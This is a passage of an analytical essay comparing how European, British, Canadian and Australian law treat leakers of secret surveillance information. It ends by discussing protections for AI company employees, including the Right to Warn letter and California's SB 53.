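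The main dispute was over the authenticity of the information. The government argued that prosecutors had authorised the taps, so Bucur had given the public false information. The Court required only that he have reasonable grounds to believe what he said, not proof that the taps were illegal. The gaps in the register, the mismatched names and the many journalists among the targets all supported his belief, and the government did not seem to contest them.

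The Court accepted that the Romanian judges could not decide whether the authorisations were forged, because Bucur had declined to start the separate procedure for challenging them. But it could not understand why they had refused to ask whether national security required the taps. They had only noted that the authorisations existed, without checking whether the "top secret" classification was justified or whether the public's interest in learning about the alleged abuse outweighed the interest in secrecy. For the same reasons, the Court found that Bucur's trial had been unfair.

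This is the most important part of the judgment for other surveillance cases, because secret programmes often have official approval. A judge approved the Verizon order that Snowden leaked, for example. Under the Court's approach, a signed authorisation doesn't settle whether a whistleblower deserved punishment, and a national court must be able to examine the grounds for it.

The Court added that if a state's security laws prevented judges from weighing the competing interests at all, nobody could properly review whether a punishment was justified. The Espionage Act, as US courts apply it, would probably fail that test.

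Romania's secrecy also counted against it before the Court. The government refused to hand over three volumes of the criminal file, including the one with the authorisations. It did not ask the Court to keep them confidential or offer a summary. The judges therefore relied on handwritten copies made by a lawyer for Mircea Toma, a journalist whose telephone the SRI had tapped. Neither the SRI's request to tap his telephone nor the prosecutor's authorisation gave specific reasons. The Court held that Romania had breached its duty to cooperate. It also refused to treat Bucur's claims as baseless when the authorities had stopped him from proving them.

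The Court had little harm to weigh against the disclosure, because the government did not claim that the SRI had suffered considerable damage. The judges themselves suggested that the disclosure might reduce public confidence in the service, but thought exposing unlawful conduct was more important. Lost confidence is an odd harm to count, because if the accusations were true, people had good reason to trust the SRI less.

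The judges did not weigh the harm to the people on the cassettes. One tape contained a call between Toma's young daughter and her mother, and Bucur's conviction was partly for disclosing private information. Toma and his daughter joined him in the case and complained about the SRI, not about him, which may explain the omission. Since *Halet*, a court would have to count harm to everyone whose calls a whistleblower makes public. Bucur would probably still win, but he would have a stronger case if he had first removed private conversations that added no evidence of the tapping.

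The judgment also leaves open how the Court would treat a leak that damages intelligence work. If one of the cassettes had recorded a foreign diplomat whom the SRI was lawfully watching, publishing it would have warned the diplomat's government and revealed little about abuse in Romania. The Romanian government could then have pointed to specific harm, and Bucur would have had difficulty justifying that cassette's release.

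On good faith, the Court noted that Bucur had explained his purpose publicly and that the government did not dispute it. It found no sign of personal gain or a grudge, and it gave him credit for approaching an overseer before the press. The judges did not discuss the political party's role in the press conference or Bucur's entry into parliament in 2000. The government could have cited both to contest his motives, though neither shows bad faith.

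Finally, the Court considered the sentence. Although Bucur did not go to prison, the conviction badly damaged his career and could discourage other SRI employees and civil servants from reporting misconduct. The Court concluded that punishing him had not been necessary in a democratic society. It awarded him €20,000 for distress but nothing for lost earnings, because he had not documented them. Toma and his daughter each received €7,800 because Romanian law did not adequately protect them against the SRI keeping recordings of their calls.

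### What Romania changed

Romania had passed a whistleblower law in 2004, long before the judgment but too late to protect Bucur. It let public employees report violations to their superiors, prosecutors, parliamentary committees or the media, in any order, and presumed that they acted in good faith. The Court welcomed the law. Few people seem to have used it at first. Of 837 complaints that disciplinary commissions examined in 2008, nine came from whistleblowers.

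The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, checks whether countries carry out the Court's judgments. In the Council of Europe's *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2021), the committee concluded that Romania had done everything required for the applicants themselves. It also thought Romania's reforms could prevent another conviction and trial like Bucur's.

The committee's findings on surveillance were much worse. It noted "with concern" that Romanian law still lacked some required safeguards against abuse, more than twenty years after the Court had first raised the problem in another case. It urged Romania to act without further delay and planned to return to the matter by December 2022.

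A month earlier, the Romanian government had defended the existing rules in its *Information Note on the question of general measures* (2021). Surveillance data collected for national security could stay classified for up to 30, 50 or 100 years, depending on the level of secrecy. The SRI said it destroyed information sooner if it was no longer useful and destroying it would not affect national security. People the SRI had watched could complain to a parliamentary committee or a court, but many would never know they had reason to, because the rules on notifying them had broad exceptions, including one for any notice that could affect national security.

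Romania therefore did more to protect future whistleblowers from punishment than to fix the problem Bucur had exposed. Twenty-five years after his press conference, the law on secret surveillance was still inadequate. His case suggests that a court can rule in a whistleblower's favor without being able to make a government reform its intelligence service.

### Whistleblower cases since Bucur

Bucur's case is the only one about an intelligence service that the registry's guide classifies as whistleblowing. The closest later case is *Görmüş and Others v. Turkey* (2016), in which the authorities searched for the person who had leaked secret military documents to journalists. The documents showed that the armed forces were classifying journalists by whether they favoured the military. The Court ruled against Turkey, so Article 10 can also limit how far a state goes to identify a source.

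A whistleblower who acts in good faith can still lose if he did not check his information carefully enough. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor wrongly accused a colleague of killing patients. He acted in good faith but had not checked the information as carefully as he could have, and the Court accepted his dismissal. An intelligence employee often has less opportunity to check because her agency restricts what she can see, and the criterion requires her to check only as far as the circumstances permit. But *Gawlik* would count against her if she could easily have looked up an authorisation and didn't.

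The Court has also refused to treat some people as whistleblowers, and the following three all lost their cases. A British prison officer sold information to a journalist, so the public interest was not his only concern. A member of Portugal's National Republican Guard passed on a rumour about the misuse of public money. A Polish museum employee sent the authorities letters about his employer but had no privileged access to the facts in them.

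The European Court of Human Rights has been more generous to people who report in private. *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024) concerned a man who reported alleged corruption by a former colleague to that colleague's superiors. Armenian courts ordered him to pay substantial damages for defamation, and he lost his flat and car as a result. The Court found that they had not properly considered his public-interest arguments or explained why the harm to the colleague's reputation mattered more. The Court says the ruling also confirms that protection can cover information a person obtains after leaving a job.

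### Delay, uncertainty and crime

Bucur waited almost seventeen years after his press conference for the Strasbourg judgment. The Romanian courts took about six of those years, partly because he repeatedly asked the Supreme Court for postponements, and the Strasbourg proceedings took another ten. Halet waited more than ten years after his disclosure for his final victory. A ruling this late can clear someone's name and guide other courts, but it can't restore a career. Bucur had lost his post and later retired because of a serious illness.

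Winning a case may not protect a whistleblower afterwards. Moldova dismissed Guja again after he won his first case in Strasbourg, and he had to bring a second case there, which he won in 2018.

Whistleblowers therefore need national courts to apply the criteria while their cases are under way, as Luxembourg's courts did for the auditor at PwC. The European Court of Human Rights expects national courts to do this, and Article 10 also affects how British courts review prosecutions for leaking. But a national court may apply the criteria carefully and still reach a different conclusion from the European Court, as happened in Halet's case.

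His case also shows how hard outcomes are to predict. The Luxembourg appeal court, the first Strasbourg panel and the Grand Chamber considered the same sixteen documents but disagreed on whether the public interest outweighed the harm. The dissenting judges complained that the majority had changed the test and then faulted Luxembourg for following the old one. The Court has no formula for weighing public benefit against harm, and it has deliberately avoided defining "whistleblower" in general terms.

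This flexibility is reasonable, because a rule strict enough to make every result predictable would probably protect some reckless leaks or exclude some valuable ones. But it puts the whistleblower at risk, because she must act before she knows how judges will weigh her case. The Court could reduce this uncertainty by developing presumptions, for example that punishment is disproportionate when an employee reasonably believed that surveillance was unlawful, tried a credible official channel and disclosed only what she needed to prove her claim. Bucur's case would fit this presumption fairly well, apart from the private conversations.

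The Court has never granted whistleblowers general immunity. In *Halet* it accepted that a disclosure "may legitimately amount to a criminal offence", depending on its content and the duty of secrecy involved. The dissenters thought this contradicted the Court's earlier statements that criminal punishment had been incompatible with free expression. The two positions are consistent if the earlier statements describe the results of particular cases rather than a general rule.

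A conviction is most likely to survive in national security cases. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), the Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 10 in the case of a journalist who had published a confidential official report. An employee who owes her government a duty of secrecy could expect less protection than a journalist if she leaked similar material without exposing wrongdoing. Bucur's case was unusually easy for him to win because Romania did not claim serious damage and withheld the file. A government that shows the judges specific evidence of harm, in confidence if necessary, would have a much better chance of defending a conviction.

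## Which countries let a leaker argue the public interest, and how do their tests work?

Leak trials take place in national courts, often years before the European Court of Human Rights could hear a complaint, so a defendant's prospects depend mainly on what the national statute lets a judge or jury consider. Statutes differ even among Canada, Britain and Australia, which all share intelligence closely with the United States. Canada gives intelligence employees a public interest defence with strict conditions, while Britain has no such defence. Australia lets some officials take evidence to the press lawfully, but not if it includes intelligence information.

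### Britain's ban without proof of damage

The Official Secrets Act 1989 treats Britain's intelligence staff more strictly than other officials. Under section 1, a current or former member of the intelligence services commits an offence by disclosing, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that came from the job. The same rule applies to anyone else whom a minister has notified in writing. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the disclosure did damage or was likely to, whereas they do for an ordinary civil servant who discloses the same information. Section 4 bans disclosing material from warranted interception, also without requiring proof of damage. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten for each offence under the US Espionage Act. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, must normally consent to a prosecution.

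Suppose an analyst at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gives a newspaper one page showing that her agency read people's emails without a warrant. The prosecution would have to prove that she worked there, that the page concerned intelligence and that she had no authority to release it. The Act gives her a defence if she had no reason to think the page concerned intelligence, but this would not help her if she leaked the page because it concerned intelligence.

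David Shayler, a former officer of the Security Service (MI5), tried to argue for more than this. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* records that he left the country on 23 August 1997 and that a newspaper, the *Mail on Sunday*, began publishing his articles the next day. When he came back, prosecutors charged him with three offences under sections 1 and 4. Before the trial, the judge ruled that he could argue neither necessity nor the public interest, and Shayler appealed.

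His case reached the House of Lords, in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002). Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, found no public interest defence in the words of sections 1 and 4. He then asked whether the lack of one breached Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. He held that it did not, because the Act does not ban every disclosure:

- A former officer may report unlawful conduct to the Attorney General, the director of public prosecutions or the head of the Metropolitan Police, and may report maladministration to ministers or senior officials. He may also see a staff counsellor, a retired senior official from outside the services.
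- If none of them deals with the problem, he may ask for official authorisation to tell a wider audience.
- If the service refuses without good reason, he may seek judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the refusal was lawful and proportionate.

If the judge upholds the refusal, the officer has to accept it. Shayler had used none of these routes before going to the newspaper. A jury convicted him in November 2002, and he received six months in prison.

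The Lords' reasoning works well for an officer who has discovered something that ministers don't know about. It also lets a judge weigh the disclosure before anyone publishes the secret, which no defence at trial can do. But the officer must ask her own agency for permission to disclose it, then sue if the agency refuses. Even telling a lawyer why she wants to sue may be an offence unless the agency authorises it. The Law Commission's consultation paper *Protection of official data* later listed access to legal advice among the problems with the Act. And if ministers approved the programme, most of the people on Lord Bingham's list are poorly placed to object.

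The Lords also decided the case six years before the European Court of Human Rights set out its *Guja* criteria for whistleblowers. That court now expects national judges to examine the value of the disclosure, which the jury in Shayler's trial could not do. A British government could answer that judicial review lets a court examine the disclosure before it is made. The strength of that answer depends on whether a serving intelligence officer could realistically seek judicial review.

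The Lords' ruling did not consider section 5, which applies to people who pass on leaked information, such as journalists, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (2011). A reporter might therefore still persuade a British court to weigh the public interest, even though her source could not.

### Ponting and Gun

Two other British leakers escaped punishment, but neither established a defence. In 1984 Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official, sent a member of parliament documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* during the Falklands War. The documents suggested that ministers had misled Parliament. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which allowed an official to give information to someone if it was his duty "in the interest of the State" to do so. Ponting argued that he had such a duty.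 The judge told the jury that the interest of the state meant the policy of the government of the day, which left Ponting with practically no defence, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985.

Parliament replaced that part of the 1911 Act in 1989 and left out the phrase Ponting had relied on. A defendant in his position today could make the same speech only if the judge allowed it, and under *Shayler* a judge trying an intelligence officer should not allow it.

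In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked an email in which the NSA asked for help monitoring United Nations Security Council delegations. The council was about to consider a resolution on war with Iraq. *The Observer* published the email, Gun admitted leaking it, and prosecutors charged her under section 1 of the 1989 Act. Her lawyers planned a defence of necessity, arguing that she was trying to save lives by preventing an unlawful war, and they asked the government for its legal advice on the invasion. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence, explaining only that it no longer had a realistic prospect of conviction.

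Leaks about spying on foreign diplomats are normally hard to justify. Gun's argument for disclosure relied less on the delegates' privacy than on the purpose of the spying. A court might have found that persuasive or considered it a matter of foreign policy, but the prosecution dropped the case, so no court had to decide.

Open Rights Group's *Response to Home Office Legislation to Counter State Threats Consultation* claims that many official secrets prosecutions failed because the leaker acted in the public interest. Ponting's acquittal fits this explanation, although British juries don't give reasons. Gun's case fits it less well, because the government may have dropped it to keep its legal advice secret. The group has a stronger argument when it complains that the present law lets governments bully people whom a jury might not convict. Ponting was acquitted, Gun was never tried and Shayler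 went to prison, so an intelligence officer considering a leak can't tell which outcome to expect.

### The Law Commission's proposal

The Law Commission, an independent body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, published its final report in September 2020. According to the summary, *Protection of official data*, it made 33 recommendations on espionage, unauthorised disclosure and disclosures in the public interest. Some would make prosecution easier. For example, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that an ordinary official's leak did damage, only that the official had a culpable state of mind. New Law Journal reports that the Commission also suggested that Parliament consider longer maximum sentences for serious leaks.

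In return, the Commission wanted a public interest defence for anyone charged with unauthorised disclosure under the 1989 Act. Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure* describes a full statutory defence that would cover journalists and other civilians as well as intelligence staff. The defendant would have to prove that it was in the public interest for the recipient to have the information, and that the manner of the disclosure was also in the public interest. The Commission did not go beyond this outline. PoliticsHome's *Reforms to UK's antiquated spying laws published by Law Commission* explains that the Commission had not consulted on the details and thought some of the central choices were "essentially political".

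The Commission also proposed an independent statutory commissioner to receive and investigate concerns from public servants and civilians. An analyst at GCHQ could then take her evidence to someone outside her agency without first asking permission. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg traces the proposal to the Commission's doubt about whether the 1989 Act was compatible with Article 10.

The two proposals would support each other. A court judging the manner of a leak could ask whether the leaker had gone to the commissioner first and what the commissioner did. Without a commissioner, courts would often face the harder question of whether an analyst who skipped the internal routes had good reason to distrust a staff counsellor or a minister. The defence, in turn, would give analysts another option if the commissioner wrongly turned them away.

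In 2021 the government "firmly rejected" the defence, in Rozenberg's words, arguing that the existing offences already complied with Article 10 and that a defence could undermine efforts to prevent damaging leaks. The Home Office's response to a later public consultation, *Legislation to counter state threats*, listed reform of the 1989 Act as longer-term work. Parliament then passed the National Security Act 2023, which replaced the old espionage offences but left the 1989 Act's rules on leaks in place.

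The present government has not decided whether to reform the 1989 Act. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) stated only that it was keeping reform "under review". More than five years after the Commission reported, Britain has not adopted any of its advice on protecting whistleblowers, though it has adopted much of its advice on catching spies.

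### Canada's defence, step by step

Canada has had a public interest defence for intelligence employees since 2001, in section 15 of the Security of Information Act, which Parliament renamed in 2024. The Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act*, current to May 2026, requires the defendant to establish the defence.

Section 15 provides a defence to two offences that only people "permanently bound to secrecy" can commit. These people include current and former staff of listed security and intelligence bodies, members of certain military units, and anyone else a senior official designated by written notice, such as a contractor's employee. A contractor in Snowden's position could use the defence if he had received a notice. The main offence is disclosing "special operational information", which includes the government's secret methods of collecting intelligence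 and the identity of its targets. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The second offence covers similar information whether or not it is true, and carries a maximum of just under five years.

The defendant must have acted to disclose an offence under an Act of Parliament. She must reasonably have believed that someone had committed the offence, was committing it or was about to commit it while purportedly working for the government. A reasonable but mistaken belief can be enough. The court decides this point first and weighs the public interest only if she succeeds on it.

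Before leaking, a Canadian whistleblower must take her concern, with all the relevant information she has, to her deputy head, the official who runs her department, or to the deputy attorney general if that isn't reasonably practical. If she gets no response within a reasonable time, she must go to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent body that reviews Canada's intelligence work, and give it a reasonable time to respond too. Until the agency took over in 2019, this second report went in some cases to the watchdog of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency. The Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Public Interest Defence* describes that watchdog's duties.

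**How the court weighs the disclosure.** The public interest in disclosure must outweigh the public interest in secrecy. The court has to consider seven factors:

- whether she disclosed more than was reasonably necessary to reveal or stop the offence;
- how serious the offence was;
- whether she tried other reasonably accessible alternatives and followed the rules that applied to her;
- whether she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure would be in the public interest;
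- which public interest she intended to serve;
- the harm, or risk of harm, that the disclosure created;
- whether there were urgent circumstances.

An emergency exception lets the leaker skip the prior reports if the disclosure was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm. She must still have meant to reveal an offence, and the public-interest balance must still favour her.

Suppose a CSE analyst finds that a manager is secretly reading a Canadian journalist's emails without a minister's authorisation. Intercepting private communications without lawful authority is an offence under Canada's Criminal Code. She takes the logs to the head of CSE and waits three months without an answer, then takes them to the review agency and again hears nothing. Finally she removes the technical details and gives a newspaper two pages that prove the interception. She would have a strong case, because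 the offence is serious, she tried the alternatives first and she disclosed little.

Now suppose a colleague leaks a programme under which CSE collects records of millions of Canadians' calls. A minister approved it in secret, and government lawyers told staff it was legal. The colleague thinks voters would be appalled, but he fails at the first stage unless he can reasonably identify an offence that somebody was committing, and ministerial approval makes that difficult. A later court ruling that the minister had exceeded his powers would probably not help the colleague, because officials can act unlawfully without committing a crime. For example, the US appeals court that ruled against the NSA's telephone records programme in 2015 did not find that anyone had committed an offence.

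Canada's test therefore excludes the kind of disclosure for which Snowden had the best moral case, the disclosure of a general policy that voters had no chance to consider. The European Court of Human Rights would at least weigh such a disclosure, even if the programme was lawful. A Canadian legislator could defend the narrower rule as more predictable, because an analyst can check a suspected crime against the Criminal Code but has no similar way to check what voters would want to know. But the rule also lets a government narrow the defence by secretly making its surveillance lawful.

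The requirement of prior reports creates a different problem. Suppose the first analyst fears that the manager will delete the logs, so she goes straight to the newspaper. Urgency is one of the seven factors, but the court can't consider any of them unless she made the reports first or someone's life was at risk, which is seldom true of an illegal interception. She would lose even though she exposed a real crime. She would be in a better position if the manager were telling a foreign government where to find a dissident it planned to kill.

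The wording also suits a case where officials ignore her better than one where they disagree with her. Read literally, section 15 protects her only if the review agency hasn't responded within a reasonable time. If the agency replies that it has looked into the matter and found nothing wrong, she may have lost the defence, however poor its investigation was. A dismissive reply from her deputy head seems to leave the defence open, because she has to go to the review agency only if the deputy head doesn't respond. A court might read the section more sensibly, but an analyst can't rely on that.

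The defence appears never to have succeeded in a reported case. Canada has brought few prosecutions under these sections. In 2023 a jury convicted the best-known defendant, the police intelligence official Cameron Ortis, of giving secrets to the targets of investigations. He maintained that he had authority for what he did, not that he was exposing wrongdoing. So Canada's experience gives little support to either side of the American argument. The country has not had a large number of leaks since 2001, which is weak evidence against the fear that a defence encourages them, but a defence this hard to use would be unlikely to encourage many.

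### Australia's exclusion of intelligence information

Australian law sets out in advance when some leaks to the press are protected. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, an official who follows the prescribed steps is immune from criminal and civil liability for the disclosure and protected from reprisals. She normally has to report inside the government first. If the investigation is inadequate or takes too long, she may then tell an outsider, including a journalist, provided the disclosure is not on balance contrary to the public interest and reveals no more than is reasonably necessary. She may also tell an outsider when there is a substantial and imminent danger to health or safety.

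Neither of these routes is open if the disclosure includes intelligence information, which includes information that originated with an intelligence agency. An external disclosure also can't concern an intelligence agency's conduct, even if the document itself is harmless. Conduct that is part of the proper performance of the agency's functions doesn't count as reportable wrongdoing. An analyst at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of the NSA, can complain to her own agency or to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent overseer. The Act gives her no lawful way to go public, even if they do nothing or someone's life is in danger.

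An Australian tax official therefore has more freedom than an intelligence analyst, but even his protection is limited. Richard Boyle complained inside the tax office about its debt collection methods and later spoke to journalists. The courts rejected his claim of immunity, holding that the Act protected making a disclosure but not the recording and copying he had done to prepare one. This distinction would be especially damaging in a surveillance case, because people rarely believe an insider who has no documents. Boyle pleaded guilty and received a twelve-month good behaviour bond in August 2025, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026 [and related Bill]* (2026).

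The case closest to surveillance ended without a ruling on the public interest. An intelligence officer known only as Witness K exposed Australian spying on Timor-Leste, a much poorer neighbour with which Australia was negotiating over oil and gas. He received a suspended sentence. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Dark day for democracy as military whistleblower David McBride imprisoned* notes that the attorney-general dropped the prosecution of his lawyer, Bernard Collaery.

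### David McBride's purpose and his documents

David McBride, a former army lawyer, went to prison for giving journalists secret documents about Australian special forces in Afghanistan. The documents were the basis of *The Afghan Files*, a 2017 series by the national broadcaster ABC about alleged unlawful killings, and an official inquiry later found credible evidence of such killings. But the appeal judges noted that McBride began taking documents home because he thought the army was investigating its soldiers too much (Euronews, 2025).

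McBride had tried official routes. The sentencing judgment, *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024) from the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory, describes a memorandum he sent to the chief of joint operations about the rules on using force. The judge accepted that this was the proper way to raise that concern. McBride also told his supervisor that military police were questioning soldiers without reasonable suspicion of a crime. But between 2013 and 2018 he took secret documents from defence premises, and he gave some of them to three journalists.

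McBride first claimed immunity under the 2013 Act. He withdrew the claim in 2022, after the government moved on national security grounds to exclude evidence from two of his expert witnesses, so no court ruled on it. Section 73A of the Defence Act, under which he was charged, punishes a member of the forces who communicates military information outside "the course of his official duty", and McBride then argued that his oath gave him a duty to act in the public interest. The trial judge disagreed, and in November 2023 McBride pleaded guilty to theft and to two charges under section 73A, for which the judge could have imposed a prison term of any length.

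McBride received five years and eight months in May 2024, with no parole for the first 27 months. The judge stressed the breach of trust, McBride's lack of remorse and the need to deter others. In May 2025 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the conviction and the sentence. According to AAP's *War crime whistleblower waits on prison appeal verdict*, they found that his oath did not oblige him to serve the public interest in place of lawful orders. Seven High Court of Australia judges refused a further appeal in *McBride v The King* (2025) because they saw "insufficient reason to doubt" that ruling. Garbutt-Young and Brown report in *'Happy to be out'* that McBride left prison on parole in August 2026, on the first morning he was eligible.

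The courts were probably right about the word "duty". If an oath of service required every soldier to decide what the public should know, the offence would have little effect. But because of this reading, the courts never asked whether Australians needed to see the documents.

McBride's case would have been difficult even for a court that considered the public interest. Canada's test depends on the leaker's purpose and would probably exclude him, because he did not leak in order to reveal killings by soldiers. He would have done better under Benkler's proposed defence, which depends mainly on the conduct that a leak exposes, though he would still have had to justify the number of documents and show that he handled them carefully. A rule based on purpose favours people who understood what they were leaking, and they are likely to have judged the risks better. But under such a rule, someone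 can also go to prison for a disclosure that an official inquiry has shown to be important.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Australian government consulted on a draft whistleblower bill in September 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Public sector whistleblower reforms* (2025) lists the bill's main proposals as a Whistleblower Ombudsman, simpler rules, and stronger protection for people who act within the 2013 Act. Human Rights Watch's *Joint civil society submission* (2025) called the bill a significant step but not yet enough for an "effective and credible regime". The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, had promised to introduce reforms by the end of 2025, but the government had not put a bill to Parliament when the Parliamentary Library reviewed the subject in spring 2026.

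It did introduce a separate bill on secrecy offences on 1 April 2026. The bill would remove criminal penalties from more than 300 secrecy provisions, and a "secret" or "top secret" marking would no longer be enough to make a disclosure criminal. This addresses the complaint that governments classify too much, but it would do little for someone who exposes surveillance. Information that an intelligence agency obtained or produced would still count as "inherently harmful", so prosecutors would not have to prove harm. Australia's independent monitor of security laws had recommended narrowing these offences for intelligence staff, but the government refused.

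The bill would protect journalists better than their sources. The authorities could still arrest and charge a journalist, or a member of a news organisation's administrative staff, over a secrecy offence, but the case could go no further without the attorney-general's consent. This rule wouldn't cover the people who give journalists information, and the government could exempt some offences from it by regulation. Journalists already have a limited public interest defence to the general secrecy offences.

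The bill would also create a new offence of improperly using official information to gain a benefit or cause a detriment. The government had in mind a former partner at PwC who allegedly shared confidential tax plans with clients. But a whistleblower who wants to stop a programme may well intend a detriment to the agency that runs it, and their guilt would then depend on whether the court found the disclosure improper. The Human Rights Law Centre welcomed the bill overall but wanted closer scrutiny of this offence and of the lack of a public interest defence.

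In the meantime, Parliament extended the general offence, which was due to expire, until 29 December 2026. The Commonwealth of Australia Gazette's *Acts of Parliament assented to* (2026) dates the extension to 29 June. The main bill was still pending in July, when the Law Council of Australia supported many of its changes but raised significant concerns in *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026* (2026).

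The three countries' rules for an intelligence employee who goes to the press compare as follows:

| | Who may claim the public interest | What they must show | Who decides | Has it ever succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nobody charged under section 1 or 4 of the 1989 Act | Not applicable; an officer may seek authorisation before disclosing | The agency, then a judge reviewing its refusal | No defence exists; Ponting's acquittal came under the older law |
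| Canada | People permanently bound to secrecy | Purpose of revealing an offence, reasonable belief, prior reports, and a balance in favour of disclosure | The trial court | No reported case |
| Australia | Officials generally, but not for intelligence information | Compliance with the steps in the 2013 Act | The court that hears the immunity claim | Not available to intelligence staff; Boyle's claim failed and McBride withdrew his |

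### The Tshwane Principles and the call on Snowden

The Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information offer a more generous model. They were published on 12 June 2013, a week after the first story from Snowden's disclosures, which was about Verizon. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them, consulting more than 500 experts and finishing the work in Tshwane, South Africa. Most people call them the Tshwane Principles, and they do not bind any government.

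The Tshwane Principles would protect an official who goes to the public if she meets three conditions. First, she must have reported inside the government or to an oversight body without getting an effective investigation or a reasonable outcome in time. She is excused from this condition if she had a good reason not to report there first, such as a significant risk that someone would destroy the evidence or retaliate against her, or a serious and imminent danger to life, health, safety or the environment. Second, she must disclose only what is reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. Third, she must reasonably believe that the public interest in the information outweighs the harm.

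Under these rules, the Canadian analyst who feared for the logs could have gone straight to the newspaper. A worthless reply from an oversight body would not have blocked her either, because the test is whether the body investigated effectively. Her colleague would also have a better chance, because human rights violations and abuse of public office count as wrongdoing under the principles, along with crimes. The principles also call for governments to publish the general legal framework for surveillance, and a secret legal interpretation that allowed bulk collection would conflict with that.

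An official who doesn't meet the three conditions could still raise a public interest defence at trial. The court would weigh much the same factors as in Canada, but failing to report first would weaken her defence rather than rule it out. Her motive wouldn't affect her protection unless she knowingly disclosed something false. McBride's annoyance about investigations would therefore not have disqualified him, but he would still have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the documents showed wrongdoing.

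The Tshwane list of wrongdoing is probably too broad for intelligence work. It includes mismanagement and waste, so an analyst could invoke it to justify revealing an expensive satellite whose existence is a legitimate secret. She would have to reasonably believe that publicity was worth the harm, but she would make that judgment herself, and a court would review it only afterward. Canada's list is too short. A legislature could reasonably settle on crimes, serious violations of rights, and general surveillance policies that the government has hidden from the public.

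The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, endorsed the Tshwane Principles in October 2013. In June 2015 it adopted a resolution based on Pieter Omtzigt's report, which repeated his call on the United States to let Snowden return and raise a public interest defence. It also asked member states to extend whistleblower protection to intelligence employees and, as far as their laws allowed, to grant asylum to whistleblowers facing retaliation at home.

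The assembly was asking for a fairer trial, not a pardon. Snowden might have lost that trial in part, because the Tshwane requirement to disclose only what is necessary would have been hard to satisfy for many of the files on foreign operations. The resolution had no legal force, and the United States, an observer at the Council of Europe, did not change its law. Britain, a full member, did not change its law either, and an intelligence officer who had leaked the same files there could not have raised the defence.

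## Which reports by employees of AI companies does the law protect today?

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter known as Right to Warn. According to TIME, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The other two came from Google DeepMind. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

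These employees mostly keep commercial secrets, not classified ones, so a tester who gives a newspaper her company's unpublished safety results normally risks her job, her shares and a lawsuit, but not a charge under the Espionage Act. She has more protection than in 2024, at least if she reports to an official. California and New York still don't protect her if she goes to the press, and the European Union does so only under certain conditions.

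### Confidentiality agreements and equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. *The New York Times* reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, another signatory of the letter, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it.

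The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI then said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo therefore appears to have kept his equity, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused. In July *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

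The letter asked companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risk. It also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and for a culture of open criticism. Its most ambitious request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first, and that they should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. These conditions are close to those most philosophers set for a justified leak.

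Companies have been slow to publish such commitments. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A company can also rewrite its policy, so employees who need dependable protection must rely on the law.

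### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). More companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since.

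The Act gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm after someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A tester who checks whether a model can help make a weapon is almost certainly covered. A security engineer who protects the weights may be covered too, but a court could limit the definition to the safety team.

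A covered employee may report a danger even if the company has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

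- give expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
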